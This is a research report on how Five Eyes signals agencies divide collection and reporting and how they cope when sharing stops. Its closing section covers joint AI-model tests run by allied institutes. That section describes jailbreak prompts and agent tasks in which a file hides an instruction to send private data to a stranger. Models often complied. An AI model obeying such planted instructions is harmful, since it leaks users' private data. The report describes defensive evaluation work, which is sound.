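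There is even less information about the United States, perhaps because NSA had no reason to write a paper on its own contribution. A leaked NSA planning list names China, North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Russia and Venezuela as "enduring targets". These are American priorities, but the list does not reserve any of them for NSA. More is known about the agency's special means of collection, which include interception satellites, listening posts in American embassies, and the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which lets it obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. The slides on Europe and Africa list both collection under that law and GCHQ's collection as sources analysts relied on.

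NSA probably covers most subjects itself and steps back, to varying degrees, where a partner has agreed to take the lead. According to the 2003 article on Australia, the other four agencies took on more of the general work after the attacks of September 2001 so that NSA could move staff to counterterrorism.

| Agency | Regions or targets | Special access or technique | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
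|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD (then DSD) | Sole reporting on Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, among others | Geraldton, Darwin, Pine Gap, three short-wave sites; regional languages | NSA documents of 2003 and 2013 | Strong, up to 2013 |
| GCSB | South-West Pacific; collection on 20 or more countries | Waihopai until its dishes closed; embassy posts | NSA's 2013 paper and other leaked files, through press reports | Strong for the Pacific, fair for the rest |
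| CSE | About 20 countries targeted with NSA, names blacked out; an Arctic role in the Cold War | Covert sites; places closed to the Americans; study of networks | NSA's 2013 paper; Moffa | Strong that the access existed, weak on where |
| GCHQ | Possibly Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Undersea cables | Leaked GCHQ and NSA files | Strong on cables, weak on regions |
| NSA | Worldwide | Satellites; embassies; legal power over American companies | Leaked planning list and slides | Fair on means, weak on any regional share |

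### How well do the familiar regional lists hold up?

Books and articles often present a much tidier division. One version appears in the 2012 edition of *The US Intelligence Community* by Jeffrey Richelson, an American researcher on intelligence, and Rouleau repeats it. In this list, the United States covers Russia, northern China, Latin America and most of Asia. Australia covers southern China, Indochina and near neighbours such as Indonesia. Britain covers Africa and the former Soviet Union west of the Urals, New Zealand covers the Western Pacific, and Canada covers the polar regions of Russia. Writers often trace the list to *The Ties That Bind*, which Richelson wrote with the Australian scholar Desmond Ball in 1985. The border at the Urals suggests that the list originally described how the allies divided the work during the Cold War.

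Another common list is usually credited to a 2012 paper by James Cox, a retired Canadian brigadier-general. In it, Australia covers South and East Asia, and New Zealand covers Southeast Asia and the South Pacific.

The two lists disagree about Southeast Asia, and the NSA documents do not fully support either. They contradict Cox's list on the most important point, because Australia was responsible for reporting on Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore in both 2003 and 2013. Richelson's list fits the documents better, but it assigns Indochina to Australia, while the 2013 papers show New Zealand collecting Vietnamese diplomatic messages and do not mention Vietnam as an Australian responsibility. New Zealand had also offered to take on Burma. Southeast Asia seems to have been divided by country, and sometimes by type of message.

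China is also a problem for both lists. Richelson splits it into north and south, which may have made sense when stations listened to short-wave and military radio, since a listener in Australia or Hong Kong could hear only part of the country. The 2013 papers do not split it this way. Australia's effort on China was "already significant" and due to grow as its forces left Afghanistan. New Zealand also collected on China, which was one of NSA's enduring targets.

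Richelson's list assigns South America to the United States, but New Zealand collected South American diplomatic communications. An agency can sometimes intercept a country's diplomatic messages without being near that country, because diplomats send them from all over the world.

The lists also don't separate interception from reporting. Because they give one name per region, they cannot show an arrangement in which New Zealand collects and someone else reports. They are best read as a rough guide to how the work was divided during the Cold War. Bill Robinson had already reached a similar view in Lux Ex Umbra's *CANSLO/C-W established in 2009* (2013), where he wrote that the agencies no longer divided the world as neatly as they were "said" to have done then. The word "said" leaves open how neat the division ever was.

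### How did fourteen countries divide Afghanistan?

The Afghanistan SIGINT (signals intelligence) Coalition is the best-documented case of many countries dividing this work. It combined the Five Eyes with nine European third parties. The fullest account is The Intercept's *Mission Creep* (2019), written with the Norwegian broadcaster NRK from Snowden's files.

NSA had little or no coverage of mobile phones in parts of Afghanistan, and too few linguists. Allied troops were already in some of those places. From 2007 the allies used devices known as dirtboxes, after the initials of their maker, Digital Receiver Technology. A dirtbox imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, which means someone has to put it close to the phones. Dutch forces ran them in Uruzgan, in the centre of the country, Germans in the northern cities of Mazar-e-Sharif and Kunduz, Danes in Helmand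 in the south-west, and Norwegians at two places outside Kabul.

The allies then sent call metadata, such as which phones were in contact, when and where, to the Real Time Regional Gateway. This NSA computer system at Bagram airfield was running by July 2008. With records from several areas, it could follow a phone from one ally's area into another's, which no ally could have done alone. It also automatically worked out where a target probably slept and who travelled with him.

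The coalition also divided language work. In October 2009 it opened a shared centre at Bagram. According to an NSA newsletter item from the following month, the centre would house more than 250 signals intelligence staff, including 120 linguists. One NSA manager marvelled that a French linguist could now use American interception to support Polish troops.

NSA's *New Policy for the Coalition in Afghanistan Is Signed* (2011) describes how the members ran the coalition. An NSA official chaired it, and a written directive set rules for adding and removing members and for releasing NSA material to them. The original nine members were the Five Eyes, Norway, Denmark, France and the Netherlands. Germany and Sweden joined in 2010, and Belgium, Italy and Spain had joined by January 2013.

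By then the members had adopted a formal Division of Effort, which NSA's January 2013 paper on Germany describes as new. According to the paper, each member was responsible for covering a specific area of interest to the coalition and shared its reporting and metadata on that area with all the others. The paper does not define "area of interest", which could mean a province or a subject such as roadside bombs. The placement of the dirtboxes suggests that geography played a large part, though the map of them dates from 2009.

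If Germany covered the area around Kunduz, German analysts would write the reports on it, and Norwegian analysts would receive those reports and the phone records behind them. The Norwegians could check that two phones had been in contact, but they might have to rely on the German report to learn what the callers said, because the paper does not mention sharing recordings. This is less sharing than the UKUSA Agreement promised the British and Americans.

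In the 30 days to 8 January 2013, six European members shared about 259 million phone records from dirtboxes. That is less than three days' worth for the similar system NSA planned for Baghdad, which had to take in 100 million phone records a day. The Europeans' contribution mattered mainly because of where the records came from. Germany became the third largest contributor to the gateway by another route, a satellite access that NSA described as unique in its paper.

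Such coverage lasted only as long as the access it depended on. Dutch troops left Uruzgan in August 2010, and the NSA chart of Dutch contributions for that same winter month shows records from Somalia and no dirtbox collection. The Netherlands stayed in the coalition, but it is very unlikely to have kept covering Uruzgan in the same way.

In a presentation, the NSA credited the gateway with a key role in 90 percent of operations developed from signals intelligence in 2011. This is the agency's own figure, and it measures the pooled system, so it does not show that dividing the country into areas worked better than another arrangement would have. Pooling also left Norway with no control over how allies used the intelligence it shared, a Norwegian government inquiry found. Some operations that relied on phone data killed the wrong people. In 2010, for instance, American special forces attacked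 an election convoy after tracking a SIM card that they wrongly believed belonged to a Taliban leader.

In 2013, newspapers in several countries at first mistook NSA's charts of shared records for proof that it was spying on tens of millions of calls in Norway, France, Spain and Italy. The head of Norway's intelligence service replied, correctly, that his own agency had collected the Norwegian records abroad. The journalists had confused collection *by* a country with collection *against* it. NSA has since confirmed the outline of the arrangement. An NSA publication (2016) describes the regional gateways as a system for American forces and coalition partners, and the agency's website now acknowledges a coalition of as many as 14 nations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

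### Why do regions matter less than they did?

Dirtboxes work only at close range, so dividing the work by place suited Afghanistan. It no longer suits most communications. Satellites had already made an agency's distance from a region matter less, and undersea cables and the internet reduced its importance further. Network operators send data by whatever route is cheap and available, which need not be the shortest. A message between two neighbouring countries may cross another continent, or sit on a server there. To intercept it, an agency must be somewhere on the route or have legal power over a company that handles the data. Britain could therefore collect Middle Eastern traffic in Cornwall.

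Sharing has also expanded. Former GCSB officials told the *Herald* that in the 1990s Waihopai kept and passed on only the communications of specified targets. In 2009 the station began to collect everything it could from the satellites it monitored, both content and metadata, and to feed it into XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching data intercepted at some 150 locations. According to a 2011 British memo quoted by The Intercept, GCHQ could search both the selected material and the full feed. A British analyst with a question about Fiji no longer had to ask New Zealand for a report. New Zealand still supplied the access, but any partner with the right permissions could do the analysis.

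Under these conditions it makes more sense to specialise in a language, a technique or a subject. According to the Germany paper, German analysts translated Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, from signals that NSA had collected. This had little to do with where the signals were intercepted or where Germany is. According to the Australia paper, DSD has primary reporting responsibility, in addition to its Pacific targets, for something "regardless of geographic region". What that was is redacted in the published copy, but it must have been a subject or a type of target.

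Technical work follows the same pattern. In 2009 GCSB was setting up its first team to map foreign communications networks and find ways into them, and an officer from the Australian agency was to lead it. In 2003 NSA staff in Canberra were helping Australian mathematicians and engineers attack the encrypted satellite network of Papua New Guinea's defence force. Australia wanted American help even though Papua New Guinea is one of its nearest neighbours.

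The wider coalitions that NSA leads made the change openly. SIGINT Seniors Europe, a group of agency heads, began in 1982 with nine members who shared intelligence on the Soviet military. NSA's *SIGINT Partnership Agrees to Greater Sharing on Afghanistan, CT, Piracy, and CND* (2010) describes the group after it had grown to 14 members. One working group dealt with terrorism and had subgroups for particular organisations and technologies. Others handled roadside bombs in Afghanistan, new interception tools and the group's computer network, and no working group was assigned a region of Europe.

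A Pacific counterpart followed in 2005. According to The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018), it started with the Five Eyes, South Korea, Singapore and Thailand, and initially focused on terrorism. France and India joined later. Members could still be targets. The 2013 paper that assigns reporting on Singapore to Australia also lists Singapore, in a footnote, as a member of the Pacific group. New Zealand was collecting on India, another member.

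Regional knowledge is still valuable. Australia kept responsibility for its near neighbours through the decade in which the internet took over, partly because few people elsewhere could read the languages. The other partners also seem to have sought Australia's expertise. Canada posted its first signals intelligence liaison officer to Canberra in 2009, almost 60 years after it had sent one to Washington. Lux Ex Umbra links this to Ottawa's growing interest in China and its shortage of China specialists. That link is an inference consistent with the timing, as the agencies have not published their reasons.

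More recent evidence is sparse, but it suggests that the next regional partners may come from outside the five. At a 2026 seminar, the Australian historian John Blaxland said that Japan and South Korea, though not members, were in practice becoming very close intelligence partners (summarised in Belfer Center, *Revealing Secrets About the Antecedents of the Five Eyes Network*, 2026). Both are much nearer to China and North Korea than any Five Eyes country is.

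## How dependent are the agencies on one another, and what happened when the exchange stopped?

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rely on NSA for technology, raw traffic and coverage of places they cannot reach. NSA relies on them for access to particular places and for some of the staff who turn signals into reports. If the exchange stopped, the four would probably lose more than NSA, but NSA would lose a few things it could not replace by spending money.

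Interruptions show more about how the partnership would survive a break than descriptions of its normal work do. The United States stopped sharing with Australia in the late 1940s and restricted what it gave New Zealand after 1985. In January 2000, NSA's computer network failed. Other agencies made up part of the loss, mainly where they already held the same signals or could collect them.

### What would each side lose?

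In April 2013, NSA desk officers listed what NSA gave each partner in return for its contribution. NSA supplied Australia with intelligence on "virtually all subjects", especially those related to the Pacific Rim, and shared technology and codebreaking capabilities. It gave New Zealand raw traffic, processing and reports on targets of mutual interest, as well as technical advice and loans of equipment, according to the paper quoted by the NZ Herald. GCSB acknowledges on its website that it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to New Zealand, and that without its partners it could not get some of the technology and intelligence it uses.

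According to NSA's paper, Canada was also a large customer for American products that protect government communications, because it had only a limited ability to make cryptographic devices itself. A lasting break would have left Canada short of foreign intelligence and in need of a new supplier for this equipment. The 1949 agreement between the two countries gave Canada limited protection, since either side could decline to cooperate where it thought its national interests would suffer.

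The US government also paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years, according to leaked documents described in South China Morning Post's *NSA pays British spy agency for access and influence*. A GCHQ strategy briefing warned that the agency "must pull its weight and be seen to pull its weight". The American writer James Bamford obtained documents showing that, long before these payments, NSA had paid for two large satellite dishes at Bude, and that GCHQ's director was grateful enough to suggest naming them after NSA's director and his deputy.

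NSA had reasons to pay. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defense secretary, said in a statement quoted by Kim and Perlin that the United States had "neither the opportunity nor the resources" to collect everything it needed alone. NSA could remedy a lack of resources in time, for example by hiring Indonesian linguists, though training them might take years. A lack of opportunity is harder to fix, because NSA cannot work from an embassy in a country that refuses to receive American diplomats, and it cannot move the Atlantic cables that land in Cornwall.

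Without Canada, NSA would therefore lose some covert sites that it could replace only if another partner had a post in the same place. Without Australia, it would lose the ground under Pine Gap and the satellite stations, along with the analysts who report on Australia's neighbours. Britain would be the most serious loss, because NSA's analysts could search the cable traffic that GCHQ stored.

New Zealand is harder to judge. The Intercept (2015) reported that the desk officer called GCSB "especially helpful" in giving NSA access to countries that the United States found difficult to reach, and put "collection on China" first among its contributions. In the same month the two agencies began formally coordinating on a plan to hack a Chinese target, though the leaked files end before any result. But Australia also worked on China, and the dishes at Waihopai are now gone. Today NSA would probably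 miss New Zealand's collection most in the South Pacific and wherever GCSB still listens from an embassy.

### Why did NSA start sharing its most sensitive traffic?

An agency that leaves reporting to a partner has to make sure the partner can see the signals. In the late 1990s, NSA staff reviewed their data sharing and found they were withholding a great deal because its classification was too high. This limited how many reports the partners could write on their own targets and made extra work for NSA's reporters, according to NSA's *TICKETWINDOW* (2003), a newsletter article by a manager who handled the flow of data.

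Suppose a secret American source picks up telephone calls in Jakarta. Australia is solely responsible for reporting on Indonesia, but its analysts are not allowed to see anything from that source. Either nobody reports on the calls or an American linguist does, in which case the division of effort has saved NSA no work.

NSA set up TICKETWINDOW in 1999 to share such traffic while hiding where it came from. Staff checked that each type of data would not give away the source or the method. In August 1999 NSA began sending GCHQ voice recordings from sensitive sources, and by 2003 it was sharing with all four partners and had added other types of data. The partners were supposed to send their own sensitive traffic in return. Some did, and the rest promised to once they had the technical means, so NSA was giving more than it got from at least some of them. Many of the partners also made similar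 arrangements with one another.

Australia's agency told NSA that more than 40 percent of its reporting now came from TICKETWINDOW traffic, particularly traffic NSA had collected. Within a year, GCHQ and the Canadian agency had each doubled the number of reports they based on TICKETWINDOW traffic. NSA's analysts also gained new sources from the partners.

The Australian figure is the best public measure of how much one of the four relied on shared collection, although it comes from someone with every reason to present the programme as a success. The figure includes some traffic from partners other than NSA, and the Australians might have written some of those reports from other material. But it leaves out the ordinary traffic that NSA already shared, so Australia's total reliance on American signals may well have been above 40 percent. The figure also rose quickly, from zero four years earlier,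 when Australian analysts wrote their reports without any of this traffic.

Later rules suggest a further change, from copying raw traffic toward searching NSA's databases. Kim and Perlin describe a directive, revised by NSA in 2015, that lets staff at a partner's headquarters use NSA databases after registration and training, though they may see only what NSA has marked as releasable to their country. A partner that searches a database in Maryland can lose access as soon as somebody changes its permissions, whereas it would keep any copies it had already received if the relationship broke down. Nobody outside the agencies knows how much the partners still copy.

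### Who controls work done for a partner?

NSA said in 1997 that some GCHQ assets existed "solely to satisfy NSA tasking". For these assets, the dependence ran in both directions. NSA needed Britain to keep them running. Britain apparently had no other use for them, so it would have had little reason to maintain them if the exchange ended. Without them, it would have had less to offer in return for American intelligence.

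The two agencies also placed staff inside each other's offices. An "integree" takes orders from the host agency, while a liaison officer openly represents their own. In an undated and heavily redacted assessment, an American liaison officer complained that GCHQ was blurring this distinction. According to the passages Kim and Perlin quote, parts of GCHQ had begun to use integrees as their representatives. Some integrees worked as special assistants in sensitive parts of NSA, where they also served as "lobbyists for GCHQ seniors in policy matters".

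The officer gave two examples. In one, a GCHQ official lobbied hard to put an integree into a post where they could see operations that NSA did not share with Britain, and NSA refused. In the other, a well-placed person from GCHQ drafted a memorandum that committed NSA to assist GCHQ. The officer did not dispute that NSA should give the assistance, but called the propriety of the situation "disturbing".

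The complaint is one person's opinion, and without a date it is hard to tell whether NSA acted on it. NSA had a directive on integrees by 1990 and issued a fuller policy in 2014, which says integrees work only under the direction of NSA's director. Even so, the complaint is useful evidence that the smaller agency also influenced the larger one. GCHQ depended on NSA, but its staff inside NSA were well placed to shape what GCHQ received.

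In New Zealand, the host agency lost control. Brendan Horsley, the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, investigated a signals intelligence system that a foreign agency had installed at a GCSB site (Horsley 2024, *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability*). His job is to check whether New Zealand's intelligence agencies act lawfully and properly. His public report names neither the system nor the foreign agency, so it is only a guess that the agency was NSA.

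The system ran from 2013 to 2020. It selected certain signals from GCSB's collection and sent them to the foreign agency, which combined them with other information to help find distant targets. GCSB staff knew from the start that this could support military strikes.

On paper, New Zealand had extensive control. Under a memorandum that a GCSB deputy director signed in March 2012, the partner would email GCSB about each task, and GCSB would reply only if it objected. GCSB would have access to the results and would know at any time how the system was operating. The two agencies would review the arrangement within two years and every three years after that.

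In practice, GCSB did none of the reviews and kept poor records. Horsley found at least 45 occasions when somebody had tasked the system, but found a stated purpose for only one of them. At other times, staff apparently learned of a task only because a large volume of data was leaving the site. Seven of the eight tasks on record for the last two years came from GCSB, yet he found no sign that GCSB could see what the system produced.

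GCSB's leaders then forgot about the system until 2020, when concerns about another partner's equipment led them to rediscover it. No record shows that anyone had told the responsible minister about it, although an acting director-general had expected the minister to be told. Horsley concluded that hosting the system was lawful, because a broad ministerial authorisation from 2008 covered it, but that failing to tell the minister was improper. He could not establish whether GCSB's data had supported military action, though GCSB's collection covered a limited area, which made this less likely.

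GCSB's dependence on its partners does not fully explain the lapse. Another partner agency that hosted the same system had detailed procedures for reviewing and approving tasks, and GCSB officials had recognised that they would need similar ones. GCSB has accepted Horsley's recommendations, which include a register of all foreign-run collection and analysis systems in the country.

The system stopped when its equipment failed in 2020. GCSB decided not to restart it and returned the hardware. Since GCSB apparently never saw the results, its own analysts probably noticed little difference. The foreign agency had at least one other host site, but nobody has disclosed whether that site could collect the same signals.

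### What happened when the exchange stopped?

Politics caused the two long interruptions, and the two short ones were accidents of a working life that any large organisation might have.

| Case | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Who filled the gap | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, late 1940s | Soviet spy scandals | American intelligence sharing | Joint work with Britain in Melbourne | Unknown; probably Britain in part | Until 1952 |
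| New Zealand, 1985 | Ban on nuclear ships | Most American assessments, human intelligence and military material | Much of the signals exchange | GCHQ and Australia's agency; NSA quietly | Until 2006 |
| NSA, January 2000 | Software fault in an overstretched network | Processing and reporting at headquarters | Interception and storage | Other parts of NSA; reportedly GCHQ | About three days |
| GCHQ, undated | Strike at Cheltenham | Work at headquarters | Unknown | Reportedly NSA | One week |

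The Australian case is the least documented. The main source is a short history that NSA wrote for its staff, republished by the naval history site Station HYPO. Lux Ex Umbra's *Second Party relations* dates the history to 2003 and notes that it gives the founding year of Canada's agency as 1964 instead of 1946, so its other dates may also be wrong.

According to this history, Soviet spy scandals in Australia in 1947 and 1948 led the American board, USCIB, to stop sharing intelligence with the Australians, and the ban lasted until 1952. The signals agency in Melbourne, set up only in 1947, kept working. It had a partly British staff and no Australian director until 1950, so Britain could presumably still provide British material, though not American. The history does not mention this.

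The United States probably gave up little by imposing the ban. American and Australian codebreakers had worked closely during the war, but that cooperation ended when the war did, and the Melbourne agency was still getting established. Washington didn't send its first liaison officer there until 1954, after the conference that set the terms of exchange. The ban therefore did more to delay a peacetime partnership than to end one. It also shows that a partner's poor security could be enough to make the Americans stop sharing.

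### How much did New Zealand lose after 1985?

In 1985 David Lange's government refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships into New Zealand's ports. The United States responded by withdrawing its defence guarantee under ANZUS, its treaty with Australia and New Zealand, and by restricting intelligence sharing. Historians disagree about how severe the restrictions were. Battersby and Ball (2023), in *The Phantom Eye*, compare the published accounts and find that they conflict on several basic points.

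Some accounts describe a near-total break. Jeffrey Richelson and Desmond Ball wrote in 1990 that American intelligence to New Zealand "virtually ceased", and that Australia's prime minister pledged not to pass any American intelligence on to New Zealand. John Ferris, GCHQ's authorised historian, writes that New Zealand was "mostly, but not entirely, expelled" from the partnership until 2006.

According to other accounts, much of the exchange survived. The journalist Richard Kerbaj writes that NSA defended New Zealand against officials in Washington who wanted to expel it. NSA's 2003 history records only that the dispute led the agency to review the interests it shared with New Zealand. New Zealand's liaison officer stayed at NSA, and the American officer in Melbourne continued to deal with GCSB.

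The evidence closest to the events supports this second view. In 1986 GCSB's director described the relationship with the Americans as "a mixed state of official cautiousness and private cordiality", in a highly classified document that turned up in 2006 among Lange's papers in the national archives. The historian Richard Aldrich, drawing on press reports of the document, concluded that GCHQ and Australia's agency did their best to get around the American ban by supplying New Zealand themselves, and that even NSA "worked gently to subvert" it.

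New Zealand soon needed this help. In July 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. GCSB's stations could not intercept the relevant French communications, so it asked GCHQ and NSA to monitor particular targets in France, and they presumably agreed. Some New Zealand officials suspected that the Americans had detected the plot beforehand and kept quiet because of the ships dispute, but nobody has produced evidence.

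A 2006 book by Greg Sheridan offers the best way to reconcile the accounts, because it separates the types of intelligence. New Zealand kept the signals intelligence it collected and received a range of other partners' material. It got very little American human intelligence or assessment, and nothing on military operations unless it was taking part, as in Afghanistan. Australian agencies had to house the American and New Zealand liaison officers in separate sections and brief them separately. The same arrangement would therefore look like an expulsion to a writer interested in military material and like a continuing partnership, with some awkward rules, to one interested in signals.

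Corey Pfluke claims that New Zealand retaliated by refusing to share what its stations collected, and so deprived the partners of intelligence on the Fiji coups of 1987. But Richelson and Ball wrote that New Zealand's contribution continued unchanged. Battersby and Ball cannot settle the matter, but they point out that if New Zealand did withhold reports on Fiji, the subject mattered little to Washington.

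The accounts of the Waihopai station conflict too. Lange presented it in 1987 as a way for New Zealand to stand "on its own two feet". Nicky Hager argues that officials misled Lange and always meant the station to join the partners' network. According to Kerbaj, NSA paid for the station. If he is right, NSA was building up New Zealand's ability to collect signals while the American government was officially distancing itself from the country.

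### Did GCHQ cover for NSA in January 2000?

NSA's main computer network crashed for the first time on the evening of Monday 24 January 2000. NSA's director, Michael Hayden, was at home watching television when he got the call, he told Drogin (2000) in *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy*. A blizzard then closed the offices for two days, so many employees learned of the crash only on Thursday, when Hayden gathered the staff and warned them to keep it secret from the country's adversaries.

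Satellites and ground stations kept intercepting signals, and NSA stored what they gathered. But most of that material had to pass through the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, before anyone could use it. In *Interview with Michael V. Hayden* (Hayden 2019), conducted in 2012, the former NSA director recalled that when Fort Meade went down, "there was no output" for three days.

NSA said the interruption lasted 72 hours, cost $1.5 million and required thousands of hours of work. Once the network was running again, analysts worked around the clock on the backlog. Hayden (2000) assured the staff in *Message from the Director re* that very little data was lost.

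Bamford has said in an interview that GCHQ filled in for NSA. This is plausible, since GCHQ had its own computers and analysts and a large supply of signals that did not depend on Fort Meade. It could have watched some of NSA's targets and reported directly to American officials, but it could not have processed the stored American traffic unless NSA had another way to send it.

The released documents neither confirm nor rule out British help. According to NSA's press statement, contingency plans called on other parts of "the NSA system" to take on some of the load, which might mean only NSA's other sites. Hayden's memory of "no output" is hard to reconcile with anyone fully replacing the lost work. Bamford was probably speaking from memory as well, because he wrongly placed the crash on a Sunday.

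NSA's *Q5 Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000), written a week after the repair, reports that users and other interested parties, including "partners", had trouble finding out what was happening and often received conflicting information. If GCHQ was one of these partners, it was probably improvising rather than following a rehearsed plan. NSA has blacked out the whole passage on contingency planning, which might have settled the question.

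The reviewers blamed a shortage of money and skilled staff, and the lack of a single senior manager responsible for the network. They found no sign of sabotage. NSA's inspector general had reported similar problems the year before. The partners had no say in how the network was funded, staffed or managed, yet some of their supply presumably stopped as well, including the voice recordings that GCHQ had begun to receive only five months earlier.

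NSA may also have covered for GCHQ. Bamford recalled that it did so when staff at GCHQ's headquarters went on strike for a week, but he gave no details of what NSA did.

### Which losses did overlap cover?

New Zealand coped with the ban on American signals intelligence because other agencies held much of the same material. NSA and GCHQ exchanged raw traffic and reports, so GCHQ often had the same intercepts as NSA and could pass them to New Zealand, as long as the British were willing to bend the American rules. New Zealand had no other source for American assessments and military material, and it went without most of them until 2006.

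In January 2000, NSA lost little data because it had stored what it collected, but its reports were delayed. A message about a trade negotiation may still be useful three days later, but a warning of an attack may not be. NSA's assurance that it had lost no significant intelligence does not account for reports that arrived too late to act on. For urgent matters, only an agency with its own access to the same target could have helped.

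A partner can also lack intelligence it needs while the exchange is working normally. According to NSA's history, signals liaison with Britain continued "unabated" through the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Falklands war of 1982, even when the intelligence conflicted with government policy. But in 1982 NSA did not yet have satellites covering the whole globe, and the one that could intercept Argentine communications was being used for Central America. "We had to negotiate very hard to get it moved," a GCHQ officer recalled in an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. NSA turned the satellite's dish towards the South Atlantic for only a few hours at a time.

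Britain had no signals intelligence satellite of its own during the Falklands War and had to ask the United States for coverage. New Zealand's stations at Waiouru and Tangimoana reportedly intercepted Argentine naval messages, so a small, well-placed partner supplied some of what the American satellite missed. Britain later bought capacity on American satellites, which reduced its need to make such requests.

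These older cases are a poor guide to what NSA would lose if a partner withdrew. Australia had little to withhold in 1948, and New Zealand's stations seem to have kept serving the partners after 1985. Neither country is known to have closed a site that the Americans needed.

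## What AI work do allied governments already share out?

Allied governments share out some AI testing, but only one project at a time. Their AI institutes have run three joint exercises and divided the last two by language, subject and stage. Britain also tests some unreleased models that few other governments can access, and its allies read the results. Neither the joint tests nor the Five Eyes' public statements on AI give any country a role like Australia's sole responsibility for reporting on Indonesia.

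Governments divide work when one of them can skip a task because a partner is doing it. Governments that sign the same advice, or that each build their own testing team, are cooperating without dividing the work. Most of what the allies do on AI is cooperation of this kind.

### Who belongs to the network of AI institutes?

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country that is not a member.

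Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The members changed the name in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed both changes. CAISI (2026) wrote afterwards that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high standards of measurement in the network.

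In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, on automated testing of language models. It covers how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model, and make results comparable. The guide doesn't assign work to any member, but common methods are a first step towards dividing the work, because an institute can hardly rely on a partner's result without knowing how the partner got it.

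Three members also published papers on separate open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just the model, France about priorities when resources are short, and Canada about what evaluators should share. Canada argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or new ways around a model's safeguards. The UKUSA Agreement made a similar exception for methods.

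### What happened when three institutes ran the same tests?

In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes divided very little of the work. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They knew that two of their three tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but used them because the purpose was to compare their own methods (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

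On school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in Singapore's. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

The gap was wider on a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. On a 100-point scale, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. The institutes did not blame a software fault this time.

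If Singapore had been the only tester, its partners would have had little reason to doubt the figure of 89.9, and would have mistaken a software problem for a fact about the model. The reading test points to a different danger, that a tester who makes less effort will find the model less capable. If the skill is building a weapon, the tester's partners will then underestimate the risk. The reasoning that led the British and Americans to keep some duplicate interception applies to AI tests too, at least until institutes trust one another's methods.

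Only the Americans ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members discussed the results and concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer. The next exercise was built around that idea.

### How did the later exercises split the work?

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French and Telugu. Some prompts were requests for help with crime, piracy or invading someone's privacy. Others were jailbreaks, which are designed to make a model ignore its rules.

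Singapore then ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and staff at each institute checked the grades in one to three languages they knew well.

The fullest account is *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones. It often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. So although Singapore could run the tests alone, it needed its partners to judge the results.

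This is a real division of labour based on language skills, as Australia's reporting on Indonesia partly is. It also means that a partner's own circumstances can affect the results. Canada reviewed the Cantonese answers, and its reviewers judged them by the law and culture facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, although the translators had written for readers in Hong Kong. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid tests under those standards. A reviewer in Hong Kong might have graded the same answers differently.

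The institutes duplicated some of the work. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the set-up changed the results.

The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which members handled different stages. France supplied test questions it had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the material, and Britain ran all the tests on Mistral Large. The United States and Singapore helped with the analysis. The arrangement resembles the one between Waiouru and Melbourne. The members had also agreed on their prompts in advance, so they had to do much less reconciling than in 2024.

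The third exercise, in 2025, was the largest. It tested agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

For the first part, members translated about 1,200 tasks into eight languages. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations of their own. In a typical task, an agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Two unnamed models behaved safely in about 46 percent and 23 percent of tasks on average. In the previous exercise, where models only answered questions, the rate of safe behavior reached about 99 percent in some categories. The comparison is rough because the tasks and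 models differed, but it suggests that safeguards built for conversation protect agents poorly.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles. They first ran the same basic test to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, such as how much text a model could produce or how random its output was. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined for the analysis, which the institutes split up for "efficient division of resources".

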